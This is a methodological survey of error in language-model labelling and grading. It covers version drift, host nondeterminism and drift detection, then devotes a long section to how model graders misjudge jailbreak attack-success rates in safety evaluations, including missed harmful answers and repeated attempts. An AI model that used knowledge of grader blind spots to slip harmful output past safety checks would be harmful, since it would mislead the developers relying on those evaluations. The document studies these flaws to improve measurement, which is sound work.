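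Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts at random. A researcher with more than three sets of labels can also test whether the agreement patterns are consistent with the assumption. Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of such assumptions because language models learn from overlapping data and their errors are correlated. They conclude that a researcher who believes a correct label exists should collect a small human-coded sample. Egami and Shin also show how to combine the two approaches by adding DSL when some human codes are available.

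## Changes between model versions

Error rates measured for one version of a model may not hold for the next, which matters if the model changes partway through a project. Suppose 20% of posts oppose the congestion charge both before and after it begins. The model that labels the earlier posts has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it marks 24% of them as opposed. A newer version labels the later posts with the same recall but a specificity of 95%, so it marks 20%. Opposition appears to have fallen by four percentage points only because the newer version produces fewer false positives.

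Version drift is a change in the labels given to the same items after the model or the service behind it changes. The changes in the first three rows of the table can cause it. Researchers also use "drift" for the case in the last row, where the texts change while the model stays the same.

| What changes | Example | Do fixed weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **The named version** | A researcher moves from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Yes, if the researcher stays with the old weights |
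| **The model behind an unchanged name** | A provider updates its model without announcing it | Yes, if the researcher runs the weights |
| **The host or hardware** | Another company's servers run the same model | No |
| **The material** | Opponents of the charge adopt a new slogan | No |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and keep a copy. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and some model names there are designed to switch to newer models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out in their book chapter, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, that names containing "latest", such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest, do this silently. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent these changes, because it only stops the software from drawing labels at random.

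### Toxicity scores from a changing service

Researchers had this problem before they used language models as annotators. The operators of the toxicity classifier Perspective retrained it from time to time, apparently sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore about 100,000 web sentences. Developers use the first part of each sentence as a prompt to test whether a language model will continue it with toxic text.

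The published scores, which dated from before September 2020, put 21,744 prompts in the toxic category. In February 2023 the service rated 11,676 prompts from the same set as toxic. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, although the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way.

Many studies kept the old scores for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the text their models wrote. This made the models look safer than consistent scores would have. The old group of "toxic" prompts included thousands that the newer release scored as mild, and mild prompts tend to lead to milder text.

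Rescoring the same outputs also changed a public ranking of 37 language models. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison with the same release. That will soon be impossible for Perspective API, whose *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so many published scores will no longer be reproducible.

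Barrie, Palmer and Spirling found similar instability in language models in 2024. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the three researchers repeated the same labelling tasks over several months, and the labels varied enough to affect downstream estimates and their statistical significance. Most of the models varied more between runs than crowd workers did, but an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computers varied less than the crowd workers.

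Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this compares several models with a single pool of crowd workers. A new team of research assistants each month might vary just as much. That is a fair objection to the comparison with people, but a closed model's labels are still hard to reproduce.

### Five pairs of essay graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores change between versions, following a plan registered before the data were collected. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives each version's average difference from the human scores, where a negative number means the model was stricter than the human raters. Because of rounding, some shifts differ by a point from the difference between the other two columns.

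| | Older version | Newer version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5** | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6** | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6** | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| **Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite** | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick** | +30 | −40 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Newer versions weren't consistently stricter or more lenient, and only two of the five moved closer to the human scores. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

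Correlation with the human scores would not have revealed the change, because correlation is insensitive to a shift that lowers every score. It rose slightly between those two versions, from 0.51 to 0.53. Sunkavalli had also predicted that a weighted form of kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, would stay the same while strictness changed. Instead, none of the five pairs passed a test of equivalent agreement, and agreement had clearly changed in four of them. Monitoring kappa can therefore show that a new version scores differently, but not whether its scores are higher or lower.

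The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and their reliability is unknown. This affects the gap between each model's scores and the human scores, but not the shifts between versions. A more serious limitation is that all the models ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the shifts could come partly from its software. Random sampling of answers is an unlikely cause, since setting the temperature to zero changed the average scores of the 11 models tested by no more than nine points.

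### A model that stopped using the scale

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out silent updates by using open-weight models with fixed weights. They had three pairs of versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. They also counted how many of the top 30% of proposals were replaced when the newer version did the scoring. Some proposals are also replaced when the same version scores twice, so the third column shows how much the change of version added.

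| | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% replaced | Added by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| **Gemma 3 to 4** | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Most of the change in Qwen was a general increase in leniency. A researcher can correct the average by comparing both versions on a sample of proposals and adjusting the scores. This doesn't recover each proposal's old score, because the ranking of the proposals also changed somewhat.

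Gemma's average score barely changed, and the difference could be due to chance. But the new version gave much lower scores to the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and higher scores to those they had rated highest. No single adjustment can undo changes in opposite directions, so the researcher has to score everything again with one version.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang prompted it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The model could evidently distinguish the two, but its scores no longer reflected the difference. Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The model used the scale normally when reviewing code.

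Someone who checked this model by reading a few of its explanations would probably have approved it, but counting how often it gave each score would have revealed the fault immediately. The 59% in the table is less informative because Mistral's rankings were already unstable, with repeated scoring by one version replacing about 45% of the top group on average.

These three pairs of models, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, show that a newer version can be worse for a particular task and that a change in the average score doesn't reveal what went wrong, but they can't show how common such a collapse is. For a finished collection, the simplest precaution is to label everything with one version. If posts are still arriving when that version becomes unavailable, the researcher should relabel the earlier posts with its replacement.

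### The same weights on different computers

Fixed weights don't guarantee repeatable labels if another company runs the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosting companies. They had eight open-weight models, run by 33 hosts, classify the ideology of sentences from British manifestos, with 100 repetitions per sentence. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about a million labels in total.

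The share of sentences that received the same label every time through OpenRouter ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, the task was repeatable at temperature zero. Always choosing the same host wouldn't have eliminated the variation, because most of it occurred within hosts for five of the eight models.

Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict standard, because a sentence with a 1% chance of getting a different label on each run has only a 37% chance of getting the same label on all 100. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the labels in a single run were unreliable. Like other random variation, these differences mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of sentences, unless one host's labels are systematically biased.

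Rounding can produce such differences even when the software always picks the most likely answer. Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together (the batch size). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors and the batch size can all change a model's responses. Models that reason before answering are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

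Results from the same model may also differ systematically between hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed differently on a mathematics exam depending on the host. Each host's result was an average of 32 runs, so random variation is a less likely explanation.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

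Suppose a model grader marks 4% of a chatbot's answers as harmful in March and 7% in April. The chatbot may have become more harmful, or the grader may have become stricter. To find out which, the developer can have people label a fixed set of answers in advance, then have the current grader relabel the set at intervals. Since these answers don't change, if the grader now marks more of them as harmful, at least part of the rise from 4% to 7% comes from the grader. If its labels on them haven't changed, the developer should look at the chatbot or at what users are asking it.

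*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests continuously for changes in the grader. For every few new answers it scores, the current grader also scores one from a fixed set that humans have already scored, and the test tracks the average gap between the grader's scores and the human ones. Random variation in this gap can be mistaken for a change. In Li's simulations, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

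Li's alternative works like a set of ten bets that the grader has changed, one on a rise and one on a fall in each of five kinds of score. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the gap moves in the predicted direction. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The chance that any of the ten ever does is therefore at most 10%, however often the developer looks. In Li's simulations, false alarms occurred in about 3% of runs.

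Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, which raised most scores slightly. With a fixed set of 200 answers and one repeat score for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 fixed answers and one repeat score for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 4 of 60 on summaries. Li calls this replacement a silent version change, but the two models have different names. The experiment shows that the method can detect a change of this size, but it doesn't measure how often providers make such changes secretly.

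A stricter grader is harder to identify because it lowers the chatbot's scores and can trigger an alarm about the chatbot first, so Li waits for up to 300 more answers before attributing the drop to the chatbot. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, the method correctly reported a changed grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the chatbot had also become worse, and Li still counted "grader" as the right verdict. After that verdict, a developer has to recalibrate the grader and then check the chatbot again.

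Before changing versions, a researcher can label a fixed set of items with both and compare the results item by item. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, although a single calibration could still be wrong by about 13 points.

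Yes/no labels contain less information, particularly for rare categories. If a fixed set of 100 answers contains five harmful ones, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% means that the new version finds three of them instead of four. The fixed set therefore needs many more harmful answers than a random sample would contain.

The fixed set also can't reveal a change in the posts being studied. If opponents of the congestion charge adopt a slogan that the model doesn't recognise, its labels on the old posts will stay the same while its recall on new posts falls. People have to code a sample of the new posts to detect the drop.

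### Open weights, accuracy and repeatability

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that findings about a closed model reliably apply only to the particular runs that produced them. Providers could reduce the problem by offering exact versions, long-term access and credible assurances of both, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that do. Even a correctly named version can become unavailable, as when Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between scoring the Portuguese essays and a second set in English. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT in roughly eight months.

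This argument is strongest when the model itself is the subject of the research. Someone who uses a model to count opposing posts is studying the posts, and can publish the labels for others to compare with human codes. Michaelov and colleagues similarly accept using closed models to propose solutions that others can verify independently. But if the model is no longer available, nobody can test a different prompt on it or extend the same measurement to next year's posts. A fixed open-weight annotator is therefore more valuable for a series of measurements over several years than for a single study.

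Closed models may be more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human coders in Marston and colleagues' study of refugee statements, while the downloadable models that McLaren and colleagues tested on EU debates fell well short of human agreement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera nevertheless recommend open-weight models as the default, and find that those with 20 to 40 billion parameters often perform well at a reasonable cost. The difference in accuracy between closed and open models depends on the task, so researchers should measure it on the validation sample. It is often reasonable to give up a few points of accuracy for a model that others can run, but not to miss half the cases in a rare category.

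Repeatability doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In three runs of a political advertising task, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera obtained F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 from Gemma 4, which made many errors each time. They suggest judging a replication by whether its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean. For these runs, that margin would be only about ±0.002. A replication could fail this test because of a harmless change of hardware, while a model that repeated the same bias would pass. It would be more useful to base the margin on how large a change would alter the study's conclusion.

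Human codes can make a finding repeatable even when the model's labels can't be reproduced, because the corrected results estimate the same quantity whichever model supplied the labels. If the original researcher keeps the posts and the human codes for a random sample of them, someone else can relabel the posts with a different model, correct the new labels with the same codes and check whether the conclusion holds.

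## Safety evaluations graded by models

When testers try to elicit harmful output from a chatbot, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. Developers and outside testers use it to compare chatbots, check whether a safeguard works, and rank jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals. Labelling errors distort this rate in the same ways as they distort other estimated shares, such as the share of posts that oppose a congestion charge. But a grader's validation results are less likely to hold in a safety test than in most social science projects.

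When harmful answers are rare, a grader can agree with the reference labels on most outputs and still miss the harmful ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*MUSE*, 2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to six models, and their grader counted an average of only 3.1% of the answers as full compliance. A grader that never reported full compliance would have agreed with theirs on about 97% of the answers. Reynolds (*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, 2026) had a language model grade 54 outputs on several questions. The grader matched Reynolds's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the question, but on none of the outputs that Reynolds had labelled a safety risk. This was a small pilot with one person's labels, but the grader had the advantage of seeing the expected behaviour for each item.

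Answers to jailbreaks can also differ from the answers on which people validated the grader. Wang and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-5.2, with a smaller safety classifier called WildGuard. Their labels matched on 98.3% of answers to direct requests (kappa = 0.65) but on only 62.1% of a sample of answers from longer attacks (kappa = 0.28). Most of the fall in kappa came from partially helpful answers, which WildGuard tends to label harmful. When GPT-5.2's "partial compliance" label also counted as harmful, kappa was 0.56 for direct requests and 0.53 for the attacks. Direct requests rarely produce partial help, so a validation sample of direct requests would barely test how the grader labels it.

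A third difference is that developers may train a model against a grader. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) used a language model's harmfulness scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers, then trained another model to prefer the better ones. Such training can reduce harm, but it works best on the harm that the grader detects. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader catches 80% of them. If training removes most of the harm the grader detects and none of the rest, the measured rate might fall from 8% to 1% while the true rate falls from 10% to 3%. The grader's recall would then drop from 80% to 33%, although the grader hasn't changed. A developer who measured the result with the same grader would report that harmful answers had fallen by about 88%, when they had fallen by 70%.

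A grader may be the same model it scores, or a related one. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on requests about crimes common in West Africa. They then had GPT-4o regrade 150 of the answers. Both graders rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Said and Sani call this a "kinship bias". If the 150 answers were split equally among the three models, the gap is four answers, which is too few to rule out chance.

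*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade 16 models, including itself, on hazards that emerge during everyday tasks such as cooking. Opus 5.5 came first with a safety rate of 92.65%, against 92.48% for GPT-6 Sol. The difference is one verdict in 585 (three runs of 195 conversations), so even slight leniency by Opus 5.5 towards its own answers would have decided first place. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 55%, so the grader evidently didn't strongly favour every Claude model.

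### Accuracy on answers another grader had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model graders do little better than chance in jailbreak tests. The study sent each of 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models in five forms, one of them unaltered. People labelled 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale, where partial compliance or worse counted as harmful. The study then tested four open graders released in 2024 on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was below 60% and varied with both the attack and the model under attack.

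Part of this result follows from how the study chose the answers. To save labelling effort, the researchers first ran another grader, StrongREJECT, on all the answers and had people label only those it flagged as harmful. The harmless half of the test therefore contained only answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. A copy of StrongREJECT would mark all 2,746 answers as harmful and score exactly 50%, however well it did on ordinary answers. Other graders that make similar mistakes would also score close to 50%.

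The results for unaltered requests fit this explanation. No jailbreak had distorted those answers, yet one of the graders, the HarmBench classifier, was right on only 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The study also shows that a different cut-off wouldn't have made the graders reliable. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that another grader, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 0.5. But the selection lowers this measure too, because it removes the harmless answers that are easy to recognise.

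A worked example with invented numbers shows why the accuracy doesn't carry over to an ordinary mix of answers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A first grader flags 820 answers, of which 180 are harmful. A second grader is right on half of the flagged answers and on nearly all the others:

| | Answers | Second grader marks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, flagged by the first grader** | 180 | 90 |
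| **Harmful, not flagged** | 20 | 0 |
| **Harmless, flagged** | 640 | 320 |
| **Harmless, not flagged** | 9,160 | 92 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 502 |

The second grader's accuracy is 50% on the flagged answers but about 95% overall. It still gives a poor estimate of how often a chatbot produces harmful answers: 5% when the true share is 2%. A grader with the low accuracy reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could therefore have high overall accuracy and still produce a badly wrong success rate.

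People in the study labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. It can show what share of the flagged answers were really harmful, although the paper appears to misprint that share. It reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped. The paper treats levels 3 to 5 as harmful and says that the number of answers falls from level 1, the least harmful, to level 5. If each level has no more answers than the one before, levels 3 to 5 can hold at most 60% of the total, so 78% is impossible.

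About 78% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the human labels, even though those labels counted partial compliance as harmful. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision, the attack that had ranked first in one comparison fell to last. That attack also made the most attempts, up to 10,000 per request.

Multiplying the share of items a model marks by its precision removes the false positives but doesn't add back the misses. In the congestion-charge table, the model marked 24% of posts as opposed, with a precision of 67%. Multiplying the two gives 16%, but the true share was 20%. The corrections based on a random sample of all items account for both kinds of error.

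Checking only the answers that the grader flagged is enough to prove that a chatbot can produce dangerous instructions, because that takes only one confirmed example. A developer who reports that harmful answers are rare needs to check the answers that the grader passed, because these may include harmful ones that it missed.

Using several graders didn't solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One grader graded 59% of answers correctly overall, but only 30% of those that the other three all got wrong. For another, the figures were 54% and 17%.

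The study also offers a shorter benchmark of the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately. Average accuracy on these was 70%, but the researchers used the same human labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers would probably be lower. Dropping the requests that are hard to grade also changes what the benchmark measures. If subtle propaganda is harder to grade than explicit violence, as the paper suggests it may be, a chatbot that readily writes propaganda could look safer on the shorter version.

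### How repeated attempts inflate the success rate

Many tests make several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of the answers. This gives the grader many chances to make a false positive. If every answer is harmless and the errors are independent,

chance of at least one counted success = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^attempts

With a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one counted success:

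| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **1%** | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| **5%** | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 harmless answers. Few validation samples contain enough harmless answers to show that the error rate is that low.

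A grader's errors are rarely independent, and the inflation is smaller when they cluster on particular requests. If the grader wrongly flagged every answer to one request in 100 and no answers to the others, its average false-positive rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts per request would produce false successes for only 1% of requests.

The results in *MUSE* suggest that the grader's errors cluster substantially. Its attacks last up to ten turns and stop when the grader reports full compliance. The paper's agreement figures imply that the grader wrongly reports full compliance for roughly 1.6% of answers. If these errors were independent, about 15% of failed ten-turn attacks would be counted as successes, or about 30 in 200. But one attack strategy produced no counted successes in about 200 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The false positives probably fall mostly on partly compliant answers,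 so they inflate the measured success rate most for models that often give partial help.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged answer to 71% with five. Collecting more answers helps less when errors cluster, because the grader may make the same mistake on all five answers to a request. Having a person read the flagged answers is more reliable.

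Even with a perfect grader, success rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method in effect had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had one. With 392 attempts at each request, a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed on 98% of requests.

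Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated 160 unaltered requests from another study 50 times each, and Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of them. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline used only one attempt per unaltered request. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline could therefore have come from the extra attempts, though the five-point gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different graders.

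Many of those 160 "harmful" requests were also fairly innocent. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two would not, and seven were borderline. A grader could correctly recognise compliance with such requests and still not be measuring harm. People who check only whether the chatbot complied would miss this problem, so someone also has to check the requests.

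### When changing the grader changes which model looks safer

Chouldechova and colleagues cite results that Andriushchenko and colleagues had published for one jailbreak with two different graders:

| | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based grader** | 24% | 40% |
| **Language-model grader** | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer with the first grader and Sonnet with the second. Haiku's rate changed by 40 points between graders, while Sonnet's changed by four. If both graders marked the same answers, they disagreed on at least 40% of Haiku's. Determining which grader was right would require human labels for both models' answers.

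Differential error can create a false gap even when the grader's accuracy is the same for both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of each model's answers. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The error rates that produce these figures are:

| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Reported success rate |
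|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 76% | 84% | 80% | 46% |
| **Model B** | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Fiedler found with biology questions that a grader's error rates can differ between models, and there are signs of this in safety tests too. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that both of their graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench reported that attack success rates fell when models wrote longer answers. Extra text at the end shouldn't normally make a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader's error rate varies with length. A model that writes long answers could then look safer than one that writes short ones.

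A grader's performance can also vary between jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues report that a grader that looked for fixed phrases gave one jailbreak a success rate of zero on every model, while another grader gave it a rate as high as 43% even for GPT models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each attack method.

### Human checks in recent safety papers

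Recent papers differ widely in how they check their graders. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested whether giving a model documents to consult makes it more likely to answer harmful questions. The table compares their check with those in three of the other papers:

| | Answers people checked for harm | Agreement with the grader | Information on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
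| **Wang and colleagues** | 140, with extra flagged answers | Kappa 0.61 for full compliance | Recall of 0.94 in the sample |
| **Deng and colleagues** | 300, chosen at random | 89.7% | None |
| **Indira Saravanan and Fraser** | None | None | None |
| **Said and Sani** | 270, chosen at random | 86.7% | 26 misses |

Wang and colleagues give the most detail. They chose a grader that was neither the attacker nor one of the models under test. The choice mattered because, on 190 answers, GPT-4o marked 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 marked only 4.7%. They used GPT-5.2 and checked a sample of its labels themselves. The sample included 50 answers that GPT-5.2 had marked as full compliance, and they agreed with 29 of those labels, a precision of 0.58.

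The recall of 0.94 is probably too high, because flagged answers made up a much larger share of the sample than of the whole collection. Each missed answer in the sample therefore represents many more answers than each correctly flagged one does. Wang and colleagues reweighted accuracy and kappa to correct for this, but not recall. Their reweighted figures imply a recall of roughly 0.8, though this estimate is based on only two misses.

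Wang and colleagues also had two people label 50 of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately on what counted as full compliance (kappa = 0.56). The definition therefore limits how precise any grader's success rate can be. For one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 13% if only full compliance counted and 49% if partial compliance counted too. They report both rates so readers can see how much the result depends on the definition.

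People also read the 30 answers in the sample that the grader couldn't label because a content filter blocked it. They found only refusals and unusable responses, so none of the unlabeled answers in that sample were harmful. Other studies could copy this check.

Deng and colleagues' random sample of 300 conversations is more representative, but they report less about it. The human checkers disagreed with the grader about the safety of 31 conversations, and Deng and colleagues don't report how many of these the grader had wrongly called safe. The sample also averages only about 19 conversations per model, too few to show whether Claude Opus 5.5 graded itself more leniently. The agreement figure was calculated after the checkers had inspected the disagreements, which may have raised it.

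Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked two secondary labels against human judgment. Two people labelled 100 answers for whether they contained the requested information, and agreed with the grader on 95% and 96%. They also labelled 100 apparent refusals by reason, and agreed with the grader on 84% and 85%. But the main result, the share of unsafe answers, came from a majority vote of three existing safety classifiers, which the paper compares only with one another, with pairwise kappas from 0.47 to 0.66.

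Relying on classifiers that others have validated assumes that they measure the same concept of harm. One of the three, ShieldGemma, has policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. It flagged only 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. A fraud answer therefore needed flags from both of the others to be marked unsafe, so the vote applied a stricter standard to fraud than to topics such as explosives, which all three flagged often. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also read some of the answers that contained the requested information but weren't marked unsafe, and thought many of them probably should have been. The reported rates of unsafe answers may therefore be too low.

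Said and Sani do report misses, but with the wrong denominator. They give a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 answers. A miss rate should be a share of the answers that are truly unsafe. The paper doesn't print the full two-by-two table, but its other figures fit these counts:

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: unsafe** | 167 | 26 | 193 |
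| **Human: safe** | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| **Total** | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The miss rate is 26 out of 193, or about 13%. The paper's false-positive rate of 3.7% has the same problem, because it divides the 10 false positives by all 270 items instead of the 77 that humans labeled negative. The rate should also be about 13%. Kappa between the grader and the human labels is 0.692, exactly the figure the paper gives for agreement between its two human experts. The paper may have attributed the grader's kappa to the experts by mistake, in which case it doesn't report how well the experts agreed.

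Said and Sani conclude that their success rates are conservative, because the unsafe answers the grader missed outnumbered the safe ones it wrongly flagged. They are right about the overall rate. The grader understated the unsafe share in the sample by about six percentage points, and correcting for this raises the rate from 64.8% to about 71%, with a 95% interval from roughly 66% to 75%.

The grader misses about 13% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags about 13% of safe ones, so it overstates the unsafe share when fewer than half the answers are unsafe and understates it when more than half are. The paper tested four ways of phrasing the requests. One had a reported success rate of 42.8%, and the highest reported rate was 84.4%. If the error rates were the same for every phrasing, the true rates for these two would be about 41% and 97%. The grader's errors would then have shrunk the difference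 between them from 56 points to 42.

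## What reporting checklists require

Several of the jailbreak papers don't report how many harmful answers their graders missed, so readers can't tell how far off the success rates are. Researchers have written checklists to prevent such omissions. Most of these checklists are disclosure rules, which tell authors what to report, rather than acceptance rules, which set how good the labels must be before anyone relies on them.

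Suppose a researcher studying the congestion charge publishes the exact model version, the settings, every draft of the prompt and all the code. Two people coded a random 500 posts before seeing any model labels, and found that 100 of them opposed the charge. The model marked 120 posts as opposed, but only 41 of those were among the 100, which gives a kappa of 0.2. Because the paper reports all of this, it fully satisfies a disclosure rule despite the low agreement between the model and the human coders.

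Labels this poor are nearly useless on their own for comparing periods. With a recall of 41% and a specificity of 80%, a true ten-point rise in opposition would appear as about two points. Readers can work this out only because the researcher published the counts. The paper's conclusion could still be sound if the researcher used the 500 human codes to correct the estimate. The paper would fail a high-kappa requirement with or without that correction, while a paper with a kappa of 0.9 would pass even if its few errors all fell in one period.

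### The GUIDE-LLM items

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 core items for studies that use language models.

They chose the items through a Delphi study, in which experts vote separately over several rounds and the organisers revise the list in between. A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 to +2, and the team then cut and merged the list to 22. In the second, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, with more than two thirds needed for inclusion. The eight items that failed became optional. These are the votes on the items that bear most directly on model labels:

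| Item | Votes to include | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact model version and access date** | 100% | Core |
| **Exact prompts** | 98.8% | Core |
| **Settings, such as temperature and number of runs** | 93.8% | Core |
| **Human validation of outputs** | 85.0% | Core |
| **Shared code** | 85.0% | Core |
| **Post-processing of outputs** | 77.5% | Core |
| **Bias or other systematic differences that could affect conclusions** | 60.0% | Optional |
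| **Possible leakage of test material into training data** | 56.2% | Optional |
| **Comparison with other models or methods** | 48.8% | Optional |
| **Reasons for the prompt's design** | 36.2% | Optional |

The experts included the core team, and the organisers offered participants co-authorship, so this was not an outside review. The votes show which details these researchers want to see, but not whether studies that report them reach better conclusions.

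The full checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, has a note explaining each item. "ChatGPT" isn't an acceptable model name, because it covers many versions. Authors who revised a prompt should describe the revisions and state whether they planned them or made them after seeing outputs. They should also explain, under post-processing, how they handled unusable outputs. This would show, for example, whether a researcher had recorded blank labels as "does not oppose".

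For item E.1, human validation, authors tick "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and describe what they did. According to the note, they should report the number of reviewers and their expertise, how they chose the outputs to check, and how well the reviewers agreed. They should also disclose whether reviewers coded independently or only approved the model's output, and whether reviewers' feedback helped to refine the prompt. Seeing the model's labels can inflate agreement, and so can tuning the prompt on the validation sample. However, the note doesn't specifically require recall, specificity or separate error rates for the groups a study compares. Authors could tick "Yes" and report only overall accuracy, even for a rare category.

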